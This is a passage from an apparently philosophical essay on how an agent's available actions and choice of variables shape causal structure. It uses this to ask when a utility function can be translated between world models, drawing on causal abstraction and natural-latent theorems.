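The laws of physics and the low-entropy past do not determine the variables, so the designer has to choose them. One proposal is to base part of that choice on actions. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) first specify which actions on a system count as basic, and then derive from them what causes what. Agents with different basic actions can have different causal structures. This puts the premise that interventional structure varies with the agent into a form that allows calculation.

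### Interventions presuppose a causal model

To decide whether an action is an intervention on X, one must already know what X affects and whether the action also affects those things by another route, which amounts to having a causal model or a good part of one. Janzing and Garrido Mejia think this causes little trouble when the variable is the position of the moon, since people would agree on what counts as moving it. It causes more trouble when economists ask whether gross national product affects employment. A government could raise GNP by cutting taxes or by building roads, but each would affect employment differently, and it is unclear which is the intervention on GNP.

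They picture the problem as a box with a row of voltage meters on the front and a row of knobs. To test whether the third knob sets the third voltage, someone could turn it and check that only the third voltage and those downstream of it change, but the experiment was supposed to find out which voltages are downstream. Opening the box and following the wires may help, though a system like a national economy has no wires to follow. Even in the box, tracing a wire from a knob to a voltage is the same kind of work as tracing one between two voltages, so it is strange to take the knobs' effects as given and treat the rest as unknown.

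An easy way to avoid the problem is to say that only the knobs can be set and not ask about causes among the voltages. De Blanc's procedure does roughly this, because it compares models by the effects of the agent's motor commands. Janzing and Garrido Mejia want to go further, because stopping there would mean giving up on understanding what happens inside the box.

### Elementary actions

Their own solution relies on some changes being easier to make than others. In one experiment, a child puts a ball on a sloping track at position X, and two light barriers further along measure its speed Y. An older child will tend to put the ball higher, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the light barriers changes how speed depends on position but not where children put the ball. Each change takes one action. To change the distribution of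 speeds while keeping the probability of each starting position given a speed the same, someone would have to change both the child and the barriers, and tune the two changes to each other.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of elementary actions on a system. X causes Y if every action in $\mathcal{A}$ is of one of these types:

- it changes $P(X)$ and preserves $P(Y \mid X)$;
- it preserves $P(X)$ and changes $P(Y \mid X)$.

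With more variables, a causal graph is valid if each elementary action changes the mechanism of only one variable, where a variable's mechanism is its probabilities given its direct causes. This definition doesn't reduce causation to something non-causal, because words like "action" and "change" are themselves causal. But it doesn't require knowing in advance which variable an action intervenes on.

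The definition can determine the direction of the arrow. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and agree with probability 0.8. An action raises the probability of X=1 to 0.9 and leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. The probability of Y=1 becomes $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and the probability of X=1 given Y=1 rises from 0.8 to $0.72/0.74$, about 0.97. This one action has changed both $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$, which the definition rules out for an arrow from Y to X, so only the arrow from X to Y fits. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that such an action rules out the reverse arrow whenever X and Y have the same finite number of values, every combination of values has nonzero probability, and the table of joint probabilities has full rank (no row is a weighted sum of the others).

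These conditions exclude the case of a barometer that perfectly copies the air pressure, because some combinations of reading and pressure never occur. If an agent can only change the pressure, the reading follows exactly, and the definition allows the arrow to run either way. The agent needs an action that separates the two, such as jamming the needle, to settle the direction. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude more generally that the set of available actions defines causality.

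The result also covers only actions that change the distribution of the cause. Suppose X and Y are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an agent's only action raises the probability that they are equal from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing $P(X)$ or $P(Y)$. The action changes both $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$, so it is consistent with either causal direction, and the agent has no causal direction to find.

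### What the direction is worth

Suppose two agents have identical statistics for these two variables, and each values Y=1 at one unit. The first agent's elementary actions change only the distribution of X, so the arrow runs from X to Y. Setting X=1 then raises the probability of Y=1 from 0.5 to 0.8, and the power to set X is worth 0.3 units. The second agent's elementary actions change only the distribution of Y, so the arrow runs from Y to X. Setting X=1 then leaves the probability of Y=1 at 0.5, and the power to set X is worth nothing.

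Two agents can disagree about which variable is the cause without disagreeing about any matter of fact. For example, suppose a pack has ten cards. Four have a 1 on both sides, four have a 0 on both sides, one has a 1 on the front and a 0 on the back, and one has the reverse. Let X be the number on the front and Y the number on the back. Fern may choose the number on the front, and then gets a random card of that kind. Bruno may choose the number on the back. If Fern picks a 1 on the front, the chance of a 1 on the back rises from 50% to 80%, so she should pay up to 0.3 for the choice if a 1 on the back is worth 1 to her. For Bruno, the back is the cause. On his causal graph, setting the front is like writing over its number in ink, which doesn't change the back.

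Woodward would say that Fern isn't intervening on the front, because she selects a whole card and so affects both sides directly. I think this is a fair criticism of the definition, which can't distinguish selecting from causing because it considers only which probabilities an action preserves. But the example is reassuring for translation, because "setting the front to 1" means one action when Fern says it and another when Bruno does. If Bruno could select cards as Fern does, that ability would be worth 0.3 to him too. A designer can give a description that both can accept by listing the cards and saying what each action does to them.

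The agents' disagreement also arises without selection in another of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's models, which has two variables on each side. Here $Y_1 = X_1$ because $X_1$ drives $Y_1$, and $X_2 = Y_2$ because $Y_2$ drives $X_2$. The coarse description includes only the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys. Two flats would behave this way if the dial set the temperature in one, and a motor turned the dial to match the temperature in the other. The average dial position would then equal the average temperature (in suitable units). A caretaker with access to the first flat can turn its dial, which moves both averages, or bring in an electric heater, which moves only the average temperature. She concludes that dials drive temperatures. A caretaker with access to the other flat finds that a heater moves both averages and that turning the dial by hand moves only the average dial position,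 so he concludes the opposite.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that even the direction of causation isn't a property of the system alone. That is true of the averages but not of the four detailed variables, about which the caretakers would agree if they exchanged notes. The averages fail the usual condition for an exact transformation between causal models, which is that every detailed way of making the same coarse change has the same coarse effects. The direction of causation is therefore in doubt here because the variables are too coarse. A translation can preserve a value placed on tenants' control of their own heating if the new model keeps the flats apart. If the new model has only the averages, it doesn't determine whether dials control temperatures, and a translation that needs an answer must invent one.

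### Balls, rabbits and farmers

Other examples have no obvious finer level to appeal to. Suppose an urn contains blue and red balls, and an agent can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and can add or remove a red ball. Swaps change both numbers but preserve their total, so they preserve a rule that gives the number of red balls from the number of blue ones. Adding or removing a red ball changes the rule but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this is surprising if one thinks of the urn as a chemical reaction that turns red molecules into blue ones, because the product is then the cause of its raw material.

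If the agent could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the arrow would run the other way, even though swapping itself would be unchanged. If the agent could swap balls and also add or remove either kind, neither arrow would fit. Swapping in a blue ball and adding a blue ball both raise the number of blue balls by one, but only the swap lowers the number of red ones, so no single rule connects the two numbers. Extra actions can therefore remove a causal direction that an agent with fewer actions would find. By contrast, extra actions can only split interventional states.

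An agent's powers over some variables can also determine the direction of arrows between distant ones. In a chain of $n$ kinds of ball, where swaps turn each kind into its neighbour, every arrow depends on whether the agent adds and removes balls at the first end or the last. If there are 100 kinds, an agent who loses the power to add and remove balls of kind 100 and gains it for kind 1 has to reverse the arrow between kinds 50 and 51. Janzing and Garrido Mejia recognise that this contradicts the usual idea that each mechanism is a separate module, and that readers may count it against their interpretation. I would instead count it against using such arrows to carry values between world models. A utility function that counts blue balls is unaffected, because all the agents agree about what each action does to the numbers. One that rewards the influence of blue on red would change sign with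 the agent's powers over other kinds of ball.

There is reason to think the urn's arrow is more than a reflection of the agent, though. If independent coin flips decide which actions happen in each round, the definition gives the same arrow as LiNGAM, a standard algorithm that infers causal direction from data without acting. An observer who could not act on the urn could still find out which processes in it vary independently. The structure depends on what happens to the urn, whether an agent or wind and rain does the adding and swapping.

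The direction of causation sometimes depends on circumstances rather than on anyone's powers, so two keepers of the same rabbit hutch would agree about it. When the hutch has plenty of food, adding rabbits increases the total eaten but not the amount per rabbit, while an appetiser increases both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits reduces the amount per rabbit without changing the total, while providing more food increases both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

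In a single sale, a cigarette machine dispenses a packet because someone has put money in. But over a whole day, persuading smokers to stay away reduces both the number of packets sold and the money taken, while a small change in price affects only the money. So at the daily level, the number of packets sold causes the takings, which reverses the causal direction in a single sale. A designer who wants to carry over the value that customers should get what they pay for must therefore look at single sales.

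In the example closest to Price's "foreigner", two farmers exchange potatoes for eggs at an agreed rate. Each thinks of his own produce as units sold and of the other's as revenue. If units sold always cause revenue, potatoes cause eggs for the potato farmer and eggs cause potatoes for the egg farmer. Janzing and Garrido Mejia don't claim to settle the case, but they suggest a test that doesn't depend on the farmer, which is to treat whichever quantity changes less when the exchange rate changes as the cause.

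### When a derived graph behaves like an ordinary one

Causal graphs are useful largely because of the causal Markov condition, which says that a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its immediate causes. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that a graph derived from elementary actions satisfies it if independent random processes control the actions on different variables. Let $\theta_j$ be the random setting that determines the mechanism for $X_j$, and let $pa_j$ be the values of its direct causes. Averaged over the settings, the joint distribution is

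$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int \prod_j p^{\theta_j}(x_j \mid pa_j)\,p(\theta_j)\,d\theta_1\cdots d\theta_n = \prod_j \int p^{\theta_j}(x_j \mid pa_j)\,p(\theta_j)\,d\theta_j.$$

Each factor on the right still involves only one variable and its direct causes, as the condition requires. The integral can be split up because the settings are independent. An experimenter who chooses settings by tossing coins meets this independence requirement, but a tenant who turns the heating down whenever she opens a window does not. Agents with goals usually coordinate their actions, so the data they generate are often unsuitable for others to use in inferring their causal graph.

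Variables outside the system can also control the actions. If the weather influences how often someone adds balls to the urn, and the number of balls influences something else, the combined graph still satisfies the condition as long as it has no loops. The arrows inside the urn then fit together with ordinary ones outside it, which Janzing and Garrido Mejia regard as their main justification for talking about causes in such abstract cases.

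They also prove that the notion of an elementary action still applies when a model leaves variables out, provided that no omitted variable is a common cause of two that remain. An action that changed one mechanism in the full model then changes at most one in the smaller model. A translation into a model that only omits variables can therefore keep the old agent's elementary actions. The theorem doesn't cover averaging, which caused the problem with the two flats.

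### Reading a causal model off preferences

Janzing and Garrido Mejia derive causal structure from what an agent can do, whereas Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, derive it from the agent's preferences among interventions. These include conditional interventions such as "if the window is open, turn the dial to 20, otherwise do nothing". Suppose a tenant is indifferent between turning the dial to 20 and turning the dial to 20 *and* separately setting the room to 20 degrees. One explanation is that she thinks turning the dial already makes the room 20 degrees, so the extra intervention is pointless. Halpern and Piermont use indifferences of this kind to recover an agent's causal beliefs.

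They prove that an agent's preferences over interventions fit a causal model if and only if they satisfy five axioms. One is a technical condition that makes preferences add up as expected utilities do. The others require that the agent has no doubts about the equations of the model (though it may have doubts about outside factors), that after any intervention every variable has some value, that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, and that influence never runs in a circle. If the axioms hold, there is a causal model $M$, a probability $p$ for each setting $c$ of the outside factors, and a utility function $U$ such that the agent prefers A to B, or is indifferent, exactly when

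$$\sum_{c} p(c)\,U\big(M_A(c)\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{c} p(c)\,U\big(M_B(c)\big),$$

where $M_A(c)$ is the full list of values that the variables take after action A.

The model represents the agent's beliefs, which may be false. Someone who would pay to push a barometer needle up because she expects this to bring sunshine can satisfy all five axioms. The theorem then attributes to her a model in which the reading causes the weather, although moving the needle has no effect on the weather. So the result does not support the idea that causal structure itself varies with the agent, just as differences in people's probabilities for rain do not imply that rain depends on those people.

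It is more useful as a method for finding out what a translation has to preserve, since it recovers the utility function and the causal model together. The causal model is unique if and only if, after any intervention, there is exactly one value of each other variable that the agent would regard as redundant to set. This condition can fail when the agent is indifferent to an effect. If the tenant doesn't care whether a light in the hall is on, her preferences may not reveal whether she thinks the dial controls it. The rival models give the same ranking of her current options, so the ambiguity is harmless for now. It would matter if the designer added actions or variables that made the hall light relevant to something she does care about.

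The utility function also depends only on the values of variables, not on what would have happened if they had been different. The flats with the working dial and the dummy dial therefore get the same utility unless some variable records the wiring. To capture the value people place on control, a designer would have to include such a variable before asking for their preferences.

The theorem also assumes that the agent ranks interventions on *every* variable inside the model. Halpern and Piermont note that which variables belong inside depends on the situation. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates, while a company deciding whether to borrow should probably treat them as fixed from outside. This is Price's distinction between fixtures and options in different terms, so the company's preferences contain no information about what it thinks would happen if someone else changed the rates.

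If two agents end up with different models, it is sometimes possible to combine them. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, imagine a policymaker advised by experts who use different variables. Two models are compatible, in their strongest sense, if the models agree about how the shared variables are related, even though each may describe the dependence in more or less detail. The merged model then preserves every conclusion that holds in either one, and also covers interventions that neither expert could represent. Alrajeh and colleagues found that models of real problems, such as crime prevention and radicalisation in prisons, often fail this test, and they introduced weaker versions of compatibility to deal with them. Earlier, Bradley, Dietrich and List had proved that no method of merging causal models satisfies a list of arguably reasonable requirements.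 (Alrajeh and colleagues think that one of the requirements is unreasonable and claim that their method meets the rest.)

### Equally good variables

The agents so far have mostly shared a set of variables and differed over the causal arrows between them. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, asked what happens if one replaces the variables with others that carry the same information. He considered pairs of particles on a line. Each particle stays where it is, and the initial positions $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The midpoint $m = (x_1+x_2)/2$ and the gap $d = x_1 - x_2$ describe the pair equally well.

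Pushing one particle while leaving the other alone changes only one position, but it changes both the midpoint and the gap. Sliding both particles along together changes both positions, but it changes the midpoint and not the gap. As Spirtes points out, whether an action manipulates a particular variable depends on which other variables the description includes. Simplicity doesn't favour either description. The midpoint and the gap both stay constant over time, and they are independent of each other too, because the positions have the same spread.

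Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended Spirtes's result to linear causal models in general. His title refers to Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Goodman used it to ask why we should prefer ordinary predicates to strange ones that fit the evidence equally well. The algebra that makes a similar problem for causal variables is short. If a system obeys $x = Bx + e$, where $B$ contains the direct effects and $e$ the disturbances, and we define new variables $y = Tx$ with an invertible matrix $T$, then

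$$y = (TBT^{-1})\,y + Te,$$

which has the same form. Eberhardt then examined how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help choose between such descriptions.

Intervening helps only if we have already decided which interventions count as single ones. An agent that can move each particle separately will find positions natural. An agent with one control that moves both particles together and another that widens the gap symmetrically will prefer the midpoint $m$ and the gap $d$. The causal variables in this example clearly depend on the agent's repertoire, but a utility function can still be translated without loss. Since $x_1 = m + d/2$, an agent that values having the first particle far to the right can express that value in the other agent's variables. Each agent can also do whatever the other can by combining its own controls, though the second agent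 has no single control that moves $x_1$ alone. Values about ease might therefore need adjusting, but values about where the particles are would not.

### A lamp with two hidden bits

Invertible redescriptions are harmless because they lose nothing, but a different change of repertoire can destroy a value. Let $p$ and $q$ be two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that never change. A lamp normally shows $p$. While someone holds down a button, it shows $p \oplus q$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Ada can look at the lamp but can't reach the button. Ben sees the lamp only while pressing the button. Cleo can look both with and without pressing.

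| $p$ | $q$ | Lamp, button up | Lamp, button down | Utility $= p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ada has two interventional states, one for each value of $p$. Cleo has four, because pressing distinguishes situations that look the same to Ada. Ben also has two, but his group the first row with the last and the second with the third. Suppose Ada's utility function is equal to $p$ because she likes the lamp to be lit. It carries over to Cleo exactly, with values 0, 0, 1 and 1 for her four states. In each of Ben's states, however, $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so both get the value 1/2. If Ben acted on the translated function, he would be indifferent between them.

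Ada and Ben have the same number of states, and neither notices anything missing. To Ben, the lamp looks like the result of a fair coin toss made before he arrived. Nothing in his experience suggests that there is another bit to ask about, so he has no basis for the analogical reasoning that Menzies and Price relied on. Only someone in Cleo's position, or Ada and Ben comparing notes about the same lamp, could tell that something had gone wrong.

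The damage depends on the environment's statistics as well as on the actions available to the agent. Suppose $q$ is 1 only a tenth of the time. When Ben sees a 1, the probability that $p$ is 1 is 0.9, and when he sees a 0, it is 0.1. The translated values are then 0.9 and 0.1, which preserve the order of Ada's preferences and most of their strength. Whether an agent with different powers can take over a value may therefore depend on facts about the environment that the original agent had no reason to learn, just as Ada had no reason to learn about $q$.

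Partial losses are possible too. If Cleo's utility is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, then translating it for Ada gives 1/2 when $p$ is 1 and 0 when $p$ is 0. Translating it for Ben gives 1/2 when the bits are the same and 0 when they differ. The two translations therefore differ when $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, where Ada's gives 1/2 and Ben's gives 0.

### Whether there is an agent at all

All of these models take the agent and its actions as given. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that these depend on a frame of reference. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice.

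Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees seems to pursue that goal perfectly, and one could say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, so we need some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

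The condition about the source of action matters most for agency theories of causation. Abel and colleagues rely on work by Kenton and colleagues, who developed a procedure for finding the agents in a causal model and noted that its results depend on which variables the model includes. If that is right, agency theories face a new problem, because they explain causes by reference to agents, but we need causal variables to say where the agents are. Menzies and Price's appeal to experience doesn't help much, since people can't tell from their own experience of acting whether a thermostat acts.

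Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, with no precise definition of a frame and no formal proof. Parts of it also don't fully support the conclusion. Including the stick changes which system we are asking about, and a person with a stick unsurprisingly has different powers from a person without one. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary while suggesting that we might choose frames by how well they help us to predict and explain, but if some frames do this better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary.

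*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system, so agency could no longer be an objective feature of anything. As it stands, this objection spells out what the view implies but doesn't refute it. The paper's positive proposal is more helpful. It distinguishes three levels of information processing and reserves genuine agency for systems capable of the highest. Two observers who disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent could then at least check which level it reaches.

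Rovelli reaches a similar view about agents from physics but draws a more modest conclusion. He argues that describing something as an agent means ignoring some of the physical links between it and everything else. A person can compress a gas by pushing a piston, and wind can compress a mass of air by driving it down a mountainside. Any statement of the form "if an agent does this to the system" can be restated as "if the system happens to interact in this way". The gas responds in the same way in both cases, so the effects need not depend on the description, even if what counts as an agent does.

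This suggests that a translation inherits part of the frame problem. Interventional states are defined relative to a list of actions, whether or not the thing performing them counts as an agent. But the list depends on where we draw the boundary between that thing and its surroundings. If we draw Ben's boundary around him alone, he acts on the lamp by pressing the button. If we include the button in Ben, he only watches, and his two states are merely predictive, but they are the same two states. For a tenant and her thermostat, moving the boundary can change the states. If the thermostat is part of her, her actions are supplying different amounts of heat, and whether the dial works is no longer a fact about her surroundings.

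### Which changes of repertoire preserve a translation

In all the models, a utility function defined over states translates exactly if it gives the same value to all the old situations that the new agent groups into one state. Gaining actions always passes this test because it only splits states, although the old function assigns no values to places that only the new actions can reach. Replacing one's controls with combinations of them that can be undone also always passes. Losing actions passes only if the old values ignored the distinctions that the lost actions revealed. Ada's value would survive if Cleo lost the use of the button, but a value placed on $q$ would not. Exchanging actions for others carries the greatest risk, because the new agent can have just as many states as the old one and still be unable to represent anything that the old one cared about.

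Values about influence are harder to preserve. They survive a change in the agent's repertoire of actions if the new model describes how each of the old agent's actions affects the things it cared about. They may not survive if the new model contains only arrows between variables, derived from the new agent's own elementary actions. In the urn example, a change in the agent's powers reversed the arrows even though every state and every count remained available. So a designer who wants to translate such a value should record the old agent's actions and boundary as well as its utility function. With that record, Fern and Bruno can each work out what the other's power over the cards is worth. Given Ada's record, Ben would know that there is a way of looking at the lamp that he lacks, but he still couldn't tell whether it was lit.

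## Theorems on when different agents must agree

Ada and Ben looked at the same lamp and ended up with states that neither could translate into the other's. Other theorems give conditions that rule this out, so that two models or two agents must agree however else they differ. The conclusion of each theorem depends mostly on one assumption. If that assumption describes the world, the theorem is evidence for a canonical target. But if it describes something the agents have already agreed on, the threat remains, because agents could differ on that instead.

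### Two models of one system

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when a detailed causal model and a coarse one describe the same system. For a litre of gas, the detailed model might follow some $10^{22}$ molecules and the coarse one only temperature and pressure. Each of their models consists of an equation for each variable, a probability distribution over outside factors, and a list of the interventions it covers. In one of their examples, a room has two light bulbs and a window, but nobody can reach the switch, so the list contains only removing one bulb, removing the other, removing both, and doing nothing.

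Two maps connect the models. The map $\tau$ takes each detailed state to a coarse state, and $\omega$ takes each intervention on the detailed list to a coarse intervention. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention $i$ on the list,

$$\tau\big(P^{do(i)}\big) = Q^{do(\omega(i))}.$$

Here $P^{do(i)}$ gives the probabilities of the detailed states after $i$, and $Q^{do(\omega(i))}$ gives the coarse model's probabilities after the matching intervention. A modeller therefore gets the same answer by intervening in the detailed model and summarising the result as by summarising the intervention and using the coarse model to predict its effects. Every coarse intervention must also match at least one detailed one, so that it represents something that can happen. If one detailed intervention adds something to another, the same must hold for their coarse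 counterparts. Without this rule, doing nothing in the detailed model could count as an intervention in the coarse one.

Rubenstein and colleagues don't discuss utility, but their condition preserves it. Let $V$ be a utility function on coarse states, and give each detailed state the utility of the coarse state it maps to. Then for every $i$ on the list,

$$\sum_x P^{do(i)}(x)\,V(\tau(x)) \;=\; \sum_y Q^{do(\omega(i))}(y)\,V(y).$$

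The two models therefore assign every listed intervention the same expected utility. A utility function on the coarse model can always be translated to the detailed one in this way. A utility function on the detailed model can be translated to the coarse one if it gives the same value to all the detailed states that $\tau$ merges.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can satisfy the condition in linear models. Suppose two dials heat two rooms, and each dial adds two degrees per unit to the nearer room and one degree to the other. Each dial adds three degrees in total, so the average temperature rises by three degrees for every unit of the average dial position, however the tenant sets the individual dials. A value placed on the average temperature therefore passes between the models unchanged. A value placed on the first room's temperature does not, because the coarse model treats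 setting the dials to 2 and 0 as the same intervention as setting both to 1. The first setting warms that room by four degrees and the second by three.

The list in this example contains only interventions that set both dials at once. If a tenant could fix one dial while the other drifted, the average position would also drift, and no setting of the average would match her intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that all their example transformations would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

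### Raising total cholesterol

Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate failure with a case that Spirtes and Richard Scheines had used. Researchers once thought that total cholesterol in the blood determined the risk of heart disease, and tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered the total. Some experiments found that a higher total increased the risk, and others found the opposite. Citing the American Heart Association, Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to two components of the total, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the risk.

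Invented numbers show what this does to expected utility.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 50 | 150 | 10% |
| Raises LDL | 130 | 50 | 180 | 16% |
| Raises HDL | 100 | 80 | 180 | 7% |

A clinic that offers only the first two diets can use a coarse model in which raising the total from 150 to 180 raises the risk from 10% to 16%. For that clinic's diets, this model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. A clinic that offers only the first and third diets can use a coarse model, also exact, in which the same change lowers the risk to 7%. If a healthy heart is worth one unit, setting the total to 180 has an expected utility of 0.84 at the first clinic and 0.93 at the second, and neither clinic is wrong about its own diets. A clinic that offers all three diets has no exact model in terms of the total, because setting the total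 to 180 would have to produce two different risks.

Exactness therefore does not remove the threat when the agents have different lists. Two agents can each have an exact coarse model of the same system, in the same variables, and still disagree about the effect of a change they describe in the same words. They agree once they separate LDL from HDL, just as the caretakers of the two flats would agree if they stopped averaging.

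### Removing the list

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that models with different causal structures can be exact transformations of each other when the lists of allowed interventions are short. Their example uses two abstract variables, which can be illustrated with a dial and a heating system. In one flat the dial sets the heating, and the list contains only turning the dial. In another flat nothing connects the two, and the list contains only a caretaker's setting both to the same value. If every state is mapped to itself, and "turn the dial to 20" is matched with "set the dial and the heating to 20", each model is an exact transformation of the other. Matched interventions then have the same expected utility, although the dial controls the heating in only one of the flats. If doing nothing is the only intervention on the list, even unrelated models can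 be exact transformations of each other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a related case in which the condition still holds after a causal link has disappeared from the coarse model.

Beckers and Halpern solve this by letting the state map determine the intervention map. Setting some of the detailed variables leaves a range of detailed states open, and $\tau$ maps these to a range of coarse states. The intervention has a coarse counterpart only if some setting of the coarse variables would leave exactly that range open. In the example with the dials, $\tau$ maps each state to itself, so turning the dial in one model can only correspond to turning the dial in the other, and the two flats no longer count as versions of each other. A stricter version, strong abstraction, also requires the coarse model to cover every intervention on its own variables, so nobody has to choose a list of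 interventions and the definition doesn't depend on what any agent can do.

Some sensible coarse models fail this stricter test. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, and then more coarsely by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because the velocity and height could be anything, so the rule matches this intervention with doing nothing. But doubling the mass of an object at a given speed and height doubles both energies. The energy model works only if the list of allowed interventions leaves out changes to the mass alone, for instance by including only those that set all three variables together.

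(Beckers and Halpern also objected that well-chosen probabilities can hide differences between models. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids that problem with a condition that doesn't depend on the probabilities.)

Even strong abstraction doesn't determine the coarse variables. It only tests a proposed map, and a system may pass the test under several maps. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which one variable with four values becomes two variables with two values each, and the result satisfies Beckers and Halpern's definition of abstraction. Examples in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) show that coarse variables also don't have to summarise separate groups of detailed ones. So strong abstraction answers the worry that causal structure varies with what an agent can do, but the structure may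 still vary with how the agent describes things.

### Natural latents

A theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, doesn't use interventions. It concerns latent variables, which an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They give the same probabilities to two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's.

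A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything that the two parts have to do with each other, so that they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

It satisfies *redundancy* if either part is enough to work out its value:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Temperature comes close to being one for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Anyone can estimate it accurately from either chunk, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk carry almost no further information about those in the other.

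According to the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Given any value of Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so the value of Alice's latent worked out from the first part is independent of the value worked out from the second. But these two values always agree, and independent quantities that always agree can't vary. If each took one value with probability $s$ and another with probability $1-s$, they would differ with probability $2s(1-s)$, which is zero only when $s$ is 0 or 1. So each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Alice's.

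Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might use $X_1$ as his latent, since the two parts are independent once $X_1$ is known, or he might use $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that if both agents have natural latents, each latent is a relabelling of the other.

This is the most encouraging result so far for value translation. If Alice's utility $U$ depends on her latent, and $g$ maps Bob's latent to hers, then Bob can use $U(g(\lambda^B))$ without loss. Alice only needs to know that he predicts the two parts as she does and fully explains the connection between them, without knowing his motors, purposes or concepts.

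### How much error the theorem tolerates

Real latents are rarely natural in the exact sense, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Suppose that Bob's latent misses mediation by at most $\epsilon_{med}$, and that someone who sees only one of the two parts still lacks at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of information about Alice's latent. Then someone who knows Bob's latent lacks at most

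$$\epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

bits of information about hers. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, finds the median result, and does the same again. She starts with no idea of the coin's bias, so every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. Either batch nearly always gives the same median as the other, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

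The bound is much less useful for Ashton's barometer. Air pressure satisfies mediation between the reading and the weather, but each matches the pressure with probability only 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the pressure. The bound is therefore 0.94 bits for a variable that contains only one bit. It would be tighter with forty such barometers in two groups of twenty, because either group would reveal the pressure almost with certainty. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way, since their bound gets worse as the number of separate parts increases.

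Bits are also a poor measure of what matters to someone. Suppose a building is on fire on one day in a thousand. The uncertainty about whether it is on fire today is only about 0.011 bits, a fifth of the error in the coin example. A translation could therefore lose the fire completely and still have a smaller error than Carol's. A designer who relies on the approximate theorem has to check separately that the translation preserves rare states with extreme utilities.

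### Where the agent's actions reappear

Neither mediation nor redundancy involves what an agent can do, but the theorem assumes that the agents predict the same observations, and actions affect what an agent observes. In both the flat with the working dial and the flat with the dummy dial, the dial position always matches the temperature, so their shared value is a natural latent. This latent is the same in both flats and contains nothing about whether the dial works. Natural latents over passive records therefore let us translate values about warmth but not values about control.

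Records of experiments can supply what is missing. Suppose a caretaker turns each dial in a building to a random setting every morning and evening, and notes the temperature an hour later. Either test nearly always shows whether the dial works, and the two results are independent once we know whether it does. Whether the dial works is then approximately a natural latent, and any agent that fully explains the same records must have it, but the records exist only because the caretaker could turn the dials.

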